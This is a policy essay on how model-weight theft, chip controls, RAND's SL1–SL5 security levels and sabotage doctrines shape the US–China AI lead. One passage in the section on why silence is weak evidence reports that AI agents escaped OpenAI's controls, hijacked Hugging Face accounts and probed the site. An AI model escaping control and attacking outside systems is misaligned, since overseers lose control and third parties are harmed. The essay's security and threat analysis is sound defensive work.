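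If a rival whose own programme is L months behind steals a new model every k months, its lag drops to zero at each theft and then grows. When k is at most L, the lag reaches k just before the next theft and averages k/2. When k is longer than L, the lag stops growing at L, because the rival's own models have caught up with the stolen one, and the average is L − L²/(2k). The table compares a rival whose own programme is 6.5 months behind with one that is 13 months behind, which is roughly where estimates place China without distillation.

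| Time between thefts | Average lag if L is 6.5 months | Average lag if L is 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 12 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 24 months | 5.6 months | 9.5 months |
| No thefts | 6.5 months | 13 months |

A policy that doubles L, such as tighter chip controls or a successful campaign against distillation, gains the leader six and a half months if there are no thefts. With a theft every year, it gains just over a month, and with a theft every three months, it gains nothing.

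Real thefts would not happen at regular intervals. If they happen at random, once every three months on average, some intervals are long enough for the rival's own programme to matter. The average lag is then k(1 − e^(−L/k)), or 2.7 months when L is 6.5 and 3.0 months when L is 13, so doubling L now gains the leader about nine days. A thief may also need time to move the file and set up the model. With regular thefts every three months, two months of such delay would raise the average lag from 1.5 to 3.5 months.

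By the same arithmetic, one theft of weights shortens a 6.5-month lag by an average of 3.25 months over the next 6.5 months. Stealing a method that doubles the output of every chip shortens the lag by 3.6 months for as long as the rival would otherwise have lacked the method. If that would have been more than about six months, stealing the method shortens the lag more in total. Good methods often spread faster than that. For example, companies reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

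### Scarce chips and faster research

The lag in this model measures only how good the rival's best system is, not how many copies of it the rival can run. A rival with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can run about a sixteenth as many copies of the same system. DeepSeek already has too few chips to serve most of its customers with V4 Pro. It could serve even fewer with a stolen model that needed more chips per answer. Controls that halve a thief's chips also halve the number of copies it can run.

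Chip controls and the security of weights therefore reinforce each other. Controls that raise L from 6.5 to 13 months add 6.5 months to the average lag if there are no thefts, but nothing if the rival steals weights every three months. Stopping those thefts adds 5 months to the average lag when L is 6.5 months and 11.5 when it is 13. A government that imposes strict chip controls but neglects the security of weights may lose most of their benefit, though the controls still limit how widely the rival can use what it steals.

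If AI speeds up AI research, a stolen model also speeds up the rival's own programme, an effect left out so far. Suppose both programmes normally advance at the same pace, and access to the leader's best model makes the rival's researchers 30% faster. If the rival starts L months behind, then t months after the theft its own programme is L − 0.3t months behind, and the stolen model is t months old. The two are equal when t = L/1.3, which is five months for an L of 6.5. From then on the rival trails by five months instead of six and a half, even if it never steals again. If it always has a recent stolen model, its own programme gains 3.6 months in a year and ends up less than three months behind.

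Nobody has measured the 30%, which stands for the difference between research with the stolen model and research with the tools the rival already has. Those tools include its own models and, through resellers, many of the leader's. The difference may be small for a released model but could be large for one that the leader keeps for its own researchers. A shortage of chips would reduce it, because faster researchers still need compute to test their ideas.

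One of the main reasons people give for racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that a small head start could grow into a decisive one if AI systems improve AI systems. But in that case, a theft shortly before the acceleration would be worth more than any theft today, because it would give the rival nearly the same head start.

### Whether racing advances the rival

If a rival can steal each new model, a country that speeds up its own AI development also speeds up the rival's. Suppose the leader gains 10 points a year on some index of capability, and the rival steals the leader's best model every three months. The rival's best model is then on average a month and a half, or 1.25 points, behind. Now suppose the leader drops its precautions and doubles its pace. After a year it has gained 20 points instead of 10, and the rival trails by an average of 2.5 points. That puts the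 rival 17.5 points above the leader's starting level instead of 8.75. The extra speed has widened the gap by 1.25 points and moved the rival forward by 8.75. Without theft or copying, a rival that kept to its old pace would have fallen a further 10 points behind.

The leader has paid for all of this progress, and both countries reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The leader also has less room for caution, since in *Racing to the Precipice* a smaller gap reduces the precautions it can take while staying ahead. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that theft lets a rival skip the research behind a model, could erase years of advantage and could make racing worse. They consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the most important priority in AI security. The paper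 discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI laboratories. Its figure of "years of advantage" also looks too high for China, which is only months behind.

People who favour racing can reply that two countries with the same model are not equally powerful. A leader with 16 times as many chips can run more copies of the model, serve more customers and earn more money to build the next one. If AI speeds up research, the leader can also run more copies as researchers. The reply is convincing for anything that depends on volume, such as economic growth or a large programme of experiments.

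A leader with more compute can run more copies of a stolen model than the thief can, but this advantage protects it less in two cases. First, the thief can stop training models and use its training chips to run the stolen one. If both countries normally devote a third of their compute to running models, this reduces the leader's advantage from 16 times to about five. The thief would then depend entirely on further thefts for better models, which makes this a dangerous long-term plan but a possible one in a crisis. Second, some harmful uses need few copies. A rival looking for weaknesses in a power grid's software gains a great deal from the first hundred copies of a strong model, and the leader's hundred thousand copies don't cancel that gain unless the leader uses them to repair the software first.

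The argument is therefore strongest against racing with poor security, and it does not show that speed is useless. A rule that slows the leader can even lengthen its average lead if it improves security. Suppose a security programme delays the leader by one month, which reduces L from 6.5 to 5.5, and lengthens the time between thefts from three months to a year. The rival's average lag then rises from 1.5 to 4.2 months.

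### Known cases

All of this assumes that thefts happen. As of December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

The closest case since then is a breach at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs open-weight models for other businesses. On 9 November 2026 it said that intruders had reached its development machines on 24 October through an outside cloud provider. Inc. Russia reports that the exposed data included model weights. An earlier breach in October affected the "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" of a limited number of customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data,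 billing info during October breaches* that the company's investigators attributed the earlier attack to a criminal group seeking money. Neither the company nor the press has linked the breaches to a government or to the weights of a closed frontier model. Much of what Fireworks runs is adapted from models that anyone can download, so the weights may have been worth little to a rival state.

Khanna's letters asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to illegally access their weights, and for details of their defences. He also worried about non-state thieves, and wrote that a hostile group with an advanced model could endanger all of humanity. Alper notes that few cases of stolen weights are known, while there are many reports of distillation. The companies did not immediately respond to her questions.

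A joint report that the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published on 20 November concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. None of its five main findings is about stolen weights, although the report also has a classified annex.

American courts have dealt with stolen trade secrets instead. The best-known defendant is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he copied confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. Prosecutors' counts range from more than 500 files to more than 1,000. According to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), the files described designs for Google's own AI chips and networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work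 as one supercomputer.

While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that planned to build systems for training large models. The company wrote in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. When he was in China, Ding had a colleague use his identity card so that he would seem to be in the office.

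In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison on the remaining counts. The State Department later imposed sanctions on his business network, and he is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions cover five entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

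The case proves that an insider could remove valuable AI secrets from one of the world's richest companies for a year. It does not prove theft by a state. The files described how to build and run the machines used to train models, and did not include weights. That knowledge would stay useful for years, but only to a company that can also get the chips. A Chinese firm with Google's chip designs would still need a factory able to make the chips.

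### Why silence is weak evidence

A company whose weights have been copied still has its own file, so it learns of the theft only if it catches the copying or later recognises the model. A government that steals a model has good reason to use it quietly. A company that discovers the theft may also keep quiet, because it fears for its customers and share price or because intelligence agencies ask it to say nothing while they investigate. Ding was indicted 22 months after his first uploads, even though he was an employee using his own accounts.

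AI companies have also missed suspicious activity on their own systems. In July 2026 AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's controls broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An outside researcher later found that the agents had hijacked two accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI says it had disclosed the May event, but it has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. Its public statements can therefore lag well behind events, though these incidents don't show how well it would detect a spy, because they were attacks by its own software on other organisations.

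The more likely a theft is to become public, the more the absence of reports suggests that none has happened. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Hearing no report should lower that estimate to 26% if such a theft had a 20% chance of becoming public, and to 8% if it had an 80% chance.

The performance of Chinese models is better evidence, at least about large-scale theft. If Chinese developers had received stolen weights every three months and used them openly, their best models would never have been more than three months behind. Measured gaps have mostly been four to eight months. Alibaba also had little reason to collect 151 million exchanges with Claude if it already had the weights. Regular theft for the benefit of Chinese AI companies is therefore unlikely. But a single theft would barely affect the measured gaps,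 and theft by an intelligence agency that kept the model for its own operations wouldn't affect them at all.

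## What it takes to protect model weights

People who work on AI security often rate how well a model is protected on a scale of security levels from SL1 to SL5. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

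### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. Each security level is the protection needed to stop one class and includes all the measures of the levels below.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls, standard security products |
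| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, logs of sensitive access, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
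| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

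Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep the weights unreadable to the rest of the computer while a chip works with them.

Each class describes a kind of operation, and one country can mount several kinds. The most capable states can carry out standard operations more than 100 times a year, but top-priority ones only a handful of times. SL4 should therefore protect a model from most state attacks until a leading state makes that model one of its main targets. SL2 is not designed to stop an employee who copies files, as Linwei Ding did at Google, because that employee falls into the same class as a criminal gang.

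### How RAND judged what attackers can do

The study lists 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- access to data or networks that are hard to reach
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
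- human intelligence, such as recruiting employees

The researchers scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

1. Experts estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it did not reach them.
2. The researchers showed the experts tentative scores and asked for corrections.
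3. Experts debated the scores in person at workshops.
4. The researchers settled on a rough average, leaving out opinions that known cases contradicted.

They then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which attackers scored above 1 on the attack route it protects against. Eight routes scored 1 for amateurs, criminals and insiders but higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could easily overlook them.

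The scores are informed opinions, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Many national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on public cases probably understate what states can do. Each score also covers a single attempt. If one operation had a 5% chance of success and a state made 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

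Experts disagreed even more about what the upper levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also argued over hardware limits on outgoing data. Weights fill a very large file, so a slow enough connection gives guards time to notice a theft, but the model's answers to users have to pass through the same connection. Suppose the file is 2 trillion bytes and each conversation produces 200 bytes of text a second.

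| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the file | Conversations possible at once |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million bytes a second (a fast office connection) | 4.4 hours | 625,000 |
| 1 million bytes a second | 23 days | 5,000 |
| 10,000 bytes a second | 6.3 years | 50 |

Tight limits suit a model that a small team uses inside the company much better than one with millions of customers. This may explain why some experts called such limits incredibly useful and others said they would severely harm legitimate use.

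### Where developers stand

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks that describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, examines two companies' plans in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that bring a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". OpenAI, he writes, committed to no concrete security measures even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo read the second version of each framework, from 2025, and the companies may have promised more since.

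Actual security can be better or worse than a published promise. In *Security*, a conference talk, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with the laboratories' security teams, so she knows more than most outsiders, but she presented this as her own estimate, and no company publicly states its level. She also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which does not meet SL2 because that level allows weights only on servers.

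Bengio and colleagues judge that protection of model weights varies between developers and may be insufficient, and that some developers have made no public commitment to securing them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to describe their protections, but a description doesn't prove that those protections are in place.

An audit would go further, because independent specialists would inspect a company's systems and try to break in. RAND's benchmarks call for outside reviews from SL2 upwards, and companies may well commission them privately. But neither Nevo nor Thiergart cites an audit that places a named company at a particular level. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing audit protocols for AI companies as the seventh most important task in the field, which suggests that auditors have no agreed method yet. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether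 the laboratories have made much progress since Thiergart's estimate of May 2025.

### The SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND concluded that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of a standard. It acknowledges contributions from the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, but this does not mean that either company has adopted the draft.

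In the draft's design, a laboratory trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in enclaves within that network, where only approved code can run. A physical limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if every other defence fails. Each enclave occupies a single building, and staff have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices.

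Protecting model weights starts with buildings, hardware and staffing, because a company can't add these quickly once it needs them. The buildings should follow American intelligence rules for rooms that hold secrets, with shielding against the radio signals that computers give off. Ordinary data-centre standards rarely require enough shielding outside classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. The chips have to protect the weights even from someone who controls the rest of the computer or tampers with the chip itself. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip designers don't plan for physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a laboratory has to press for them while the designer is still planning the chip.

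Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government, or whether anyone can reliably detect data that an enemy has planted to corrupt a model. They are also unsure whether long-distance connections can be secured against leading states. If they can't, developers might have to give up training a model across several sites.

The draft is mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more inside the company than on sale. Such a laboratory could afford to cut the model off from customers. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, according to the draft. On that schedule, a laboratory could need SL5 before it is able to achieve it. Even with every building ready, protecting the model would take six months, which is almost as long as the present American lead, and a thief could take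 the model at any point during that time.

A developer that needs strong protection within a year or two will have to do without much of SL5. It can still reduce the number of people with access, replace direct access to the weights with software that makes copying hard, and isolate the servers it already has. Nevo proposes small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. Such a site could be far smaller than a training centre because a few servers can run a copy of a large model. It could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training, though moving the model there would not undo a theft that happened during training. In 2025, Thiergart thought the industry was about three years late and hoped for less than full protection, but she thought it could make attacks a lot more expensive.

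### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

A rival that fails to steal the weights can still try to steal the methods used to develop them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods, with advice from 20 experts. It lists 44 routes of attack in the same nine categories and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting against the same five classes of attacker.

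A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, and a thief has to move an enormous file to steal them, but a method may exist in code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who has worked with it. Participants in the study's workshop said that even the transformer design could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A page of text is about 3,000 bytes, so even the tightest limit in the table above would let it through in a third of a second.

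The most valuable methods are not necessarily the most complicated, so size offers no natural defence. The experts considered human intelligence the most serious threat, including what employees unintentionally give away in conversation or at conferences. Several routes were feasible even for amateurs because they depend on the defender's mistakes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main remedy, dividing knowledge so that nobody learns more than their work requires. Teams do this informally at ISL2 and set up formal compartments, each with its own access list, at ISL3. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and staff accept strict travel rules and report their relationships. At ISL5, nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, nobody works on protected methods from home, and some staff may live on site.

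These rules interfere with research more than a guarded server does, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts disagreed about whether particular security methods were worth it, though they generally did not deny that strong security was needed or that its cost was high. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods, which makes sense if the methods will soon spread anyway.

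Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a tenfold difference in compute equals 12 months of lead, a year of improvement at that rate equals between five and six months. A rival would gain that much only if it learned a year's worth of new methods at once and would otherwise have learned none of them.

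### What security costs the leader

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft alone spends that much on AI in a year, so the industry could afford them. Some of the money would also pay for computing capacity that companies need anyway. If strong security made all of the leader's compute 10% more expensive, the leader would lose about half a month of its lead, according to the formula in the first section.

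Slower research could be a much greater drawback, but nobody seems to have measured how much SL4 or SL5 would slow a laboratory down. The previous section's model of theft can still be used to calculate the longest delay worth accepting. In that model, a rival's own programme is L months behind, and each theft briefly reduces its lag to zero. Security that stops the thefts but delays every later model by d months leaves a steady lead of L − d. Judged by its effect on the lead alone, this security is worthwhile if d is smaller than the average amount by which thefts would have shortened the lead.

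| Thefts that security prevents | Longest delay worth accepting if L is 6.5 months | If L is 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| One every three months | 5.0 months | 11.5 months |
| One a year | 1.8 months | 7.0 months |
| One every two years | 0.9 months | 3.5 months |

A delay of six weeks (1.4 months) is therefore worth accepting if thefts happen yearly, but not if they happen every two years and the rival is only six and a half months behind. If the chance of a theft is 10% a year, the longest acceptable delay falls to about five days with that same lead, or three weeks if L is 13 months. Regular theft on behalf of Chinese AI companies seems unlikely so far, so protecting the lead does not by itself justify a long delay for every model today. The case is stronger for an unreleased model that could speed up research or help attack power grids, because an average over several years does not show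 how much damage one theft at the wrong moment could do.

A permanent slowdown is worse than a single delay because the loss keeps growing. If security slows research by 10%, the leader has lost as much after 18 months as a yearly theft would take away on average. This favours the task force's plan to prepare the strictest measures in advance and use them only when a model is valuable enough. Construction can go ahead without disrupting researchers, but restrictions on what they may read, discuss or combine slow them from the first day.

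The effect of hiring restrictions is harder to express in months. Thiergart informally estimates that a very high proportion of the laboratories' technical staff are not American citizens, and that some of them are irreplaceable. A rule that admitted only citizens could drive people away to work for a rival. She considers government security clearances too slow for the industry, and expects that dividing work into strict compartments, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. She also doubts that leading engineers would move to the desert to be near a data centre.

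To avoid some of these losses, the SL5 draft allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco and replaces government clearances with five tiers of private vetting. Employees with the most access face interviews, close monitoring and restrictions on their next job. Some good researchers would probably still prefer a laboratory with fewer demands, so each company has a reason to wait for its competitors to adopt such measures first.

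### Who should bear the cost

Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. A company bears only part of the harm from a breach, and if it spends heavily while its American competitors don't, it falls behind them. To illustrate the first reason with invented figures, suppose a security programme costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If the theft would cost the company $5 billion and the rest of the country $45 billion, the programme saves the company $0.5 billion on average and the country as a whole $5 billion, so the company would refuse to pay for it even though the country would gain.

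A mandate would put the same burden on every domestic competitor. The government could require SL3 for the most capable models, or make security a condition of approval before training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. But a law that demanded SL5 today would amount to a ban, since nobody can meet it. RAND does not offer its benchmarks as a complete standard, and warns that a fixed list of measures can distract a company from its own weak points. Strength in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a developer could satisfy most of the list and still be easy to steal from. A mandate would also delay every developer, including those that no state is trying to steal from.

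Subsidies avoid some of the resistance. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in measures that no single company can justify commercially. Taxpayers might pay for protection that rich companies would have bought anyway, and exemptions from building rules could shift burdens onto neighbours. A government that pays for a security level also needs an auditor who can confirm that the company has reached it.

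Government agencies can also help directly. The simplest form of help is guidance. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, compares AI data centres with older supercomputers to find security gaps. Nevo wants much more, including secret intelligence about threats, quarterly test attacks by American spy agencies, and government-owned data centres run jointly by public and private partners. Some of this expertise exists only within governments, and he argues that developing the tools would not in itself slow AI progress.

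Companies may hesitate to let the government so close to their most valuable property, and using a few shared sites would concentrate an enemy's targets. Agencies would also have to coordinate with one another and with chipmakers and laboratories on a tight schedule. State involvement does not guarantee safety either. RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security include several American intelligence agencies.

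## How a rival responds to being slowed

The calculations so far mostly assume that China's pace depends on its chips and on what it can copy, and that its government does not react to American policy. The government could react by putting more money into AI, retaliating through trade, sabotaging American projects or negotiating. Each response would change how much a lead is worth.

### Trying harder

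The AI Futures Project estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. That increase adds 2.2 months to the American lead, according to an earlier calculation. If the companies responded by spending 60% more, they would have as much compute as without the controls, and the 2.2 months would disappear. If they doubled their spending, they would have a quarter more compute and be about a month closer to the United States than without the controls.

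Companies can pay a higher price for chips more easily than they can get around a firm limit on the number available, though, and Huawei is already short of memory for the chips it designs. Extra money would help sooner with salaries and data.

Whether China would make such an effort depends on what its leaders want. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). They don't find the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom probably believe it.

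China's economic planning also emphasises wide use of AI. In October 2025 the Communist Party published its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The recommendations call for full implementation of "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, research, public services and government. They also call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in technologies such as chips and machine tools, but they do not make superintelligence a goal.

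Beijing's decisions about chips may be better evidence than its plans, because they required it to give something up. In 2026 it withheld approval for large imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington was willing to license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought it would decide everything, would probably have taken the chips. Refusing them makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest and wants to stop depending on the United States. By the same test, Washington hasn't raced consistently either, since Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

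Some Chinese companies have more ambitious aims. DeepSeek's founder believes in superintelligence, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about it. The government could also have secretly decided to race, though its public plans and import decisions make that less likely.

Pressure might still turn a follower into a racer. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that officials in Beijing know many Americans expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In 2025 he thought those officials had probably not worked out what this belief implied. President Trump has since stated the belief himself. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*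 (Frudd, 2026), he told reporters after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI is short for "super intelligence", his preferred term.

If Triolo is right, China's response depends on the stated purpose of the controls as well as the shortage of chips. Beijing has more reason to race if it thinks the controls are meant to gain Washington permanent dominance than if it thinks they are meant to keep chips from the Chinese military, even if Washington withholds the same chips in both cases. So far, the most visible reaction has been a greater effort to make chips at home. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push companies towards self-sufficiency.

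### Retaliation

China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. In late September 2025 Washington extended its technology export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and Beijing responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. According to Infostart's *Donald Trump méltatja a kínai alkut, ami szakértők szerint csak tűzszünet* (2025), both sides agreed at the end of October to suspend their new measures for a year. The Greek news site Euro2day reports that China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the suspension of the American rule on subsidiaries.

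The rule had lasted about a month. China's retaliation very likely helped get it suspended, but the same deal covered tariffs, port fees, farm goods and fentanyl, so it's hard to tell which concession was made in return for which. China had also used rare earths against tariffs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Triolo lists bans on critical minerals among China's responses to American controls. He expected the bans to stop production at some electric car companies at first, and later to force Western countries to build their own entire supply chains.

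Retaliation makes a lead based on export controls less dependable, though it doesn't directly improve Chinese models. A president who needs minerals or wants to sell soybeans can trade away a control at a single meeting, which is harder to do with a lead that comes from better research. If that happens, a developer that had counted on the extra months would lose them.

Chinese officials again threatened to retaliate after the United States restricted remote access to chips in November 2026. The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the rule "economic coercion" and said China would take "necessary measures", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry had used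 the same wording about the Biden administration's rule of January 2025, according to Shine's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports*, so the wording is a poor guide to what China will do. At the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials responded to the distillation accusations by defending the practice, without threatening to retaliate.

Beijing has reasons to hold back. The trade truce with the United States runs until January 2027, and China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers was due to expire in late November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China's priority is to stop export controls from escalating further and that it should not reimpose its controls on rare earths yet, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Some pressure continues,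 though, as rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

### Sabotage

A country that fears permanent defeat may decide that a trade war is too weak a response. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will prevent each other from reaching superintelligence first:

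1. A state that controlled superintelligence could dominate all others, and a state that lost control of it could endanger them.
2. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds.
3. They have several ways to do so, from covert cyberattacks on training to missile strikes on data centres.
4. A state that expects such attacks has little to gain from an open bid for dominance.

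Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in it.

The argument can be reduced to an inequality, which is not taken from their paper. Let q be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the leader's project will lead to domination. Let s be the probability that sabotage would prevent this, and let c be the expected cost of the sabotage, including the risk of war, as a share of the harm of being dominated. The rival gains from sabotage if:

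q × s > c

If s is 50% and the rival thinks there is a 5% chance of domination, it will accept losses of up to 2.5% of that harm. If it thinks the chance is 40%, it will accept up to 20%. A bigger lead normally raises q, the rival's estimate of this chance. On this reasoning, a lead of a few months can last because it doesn't threaten anyone's survival, but a lead large enough to make dominance likely gives rivals a reason to attack and end it.

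*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses the same reasoning to argue against a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. If governments know that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it could start a war between great powers. Racing would also make developers more likely to lose control of the system. Even winning would be dangerous, because a government with so much power could undermine democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the assumptions used to justify a race imply that it would defeat its own purpose.

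They describe the result as a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers shared restraint to racing alone, but it still races if it expects the other to. A changed version of the payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this. Suppose a country gets 3 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If the rival holds back with probability r, holding back yields 3r points on average and racing yields 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. Holding back is therefore better when r is above 50%, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is better whatever the value of r.

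### Whether anyone would attack

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack in time. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which keeps q low. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and a strike on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They draw here on work by RAND and by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably wouldn't work.

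If these doubts are right, a country can hold a large lead more safely than *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. But Rendall and colleagues think governments might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. The lead could then provoke an attack within weeks, even if other countries had tolerated it for years.

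A rival would also have to know when to act. Outsiders can't count AI capabilities the way they count planes and missiles, and even the tests developers use are imprecise. A government could attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence, or notice the real one too late. Triolo thinks this uncertainty gives states a reason to consider attacking early, and that merely believing the other side is ahead may be enough. He thinks secrecy about a small lead could be as dangerous as a large, visible lead.

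Sabotage that only delays the leader is less useful against a large lead. If each successful operation delays the leader by two months, a rival six and a half months behind needs four operations to catch up, and one two years behind needs twelve. After the first few, the leader would probably have found the weakness or retaliated. A large lead gives a rival more reason to attack but makes a series of small attacks less likely to close the gap, so the rival might choose something more drastic.

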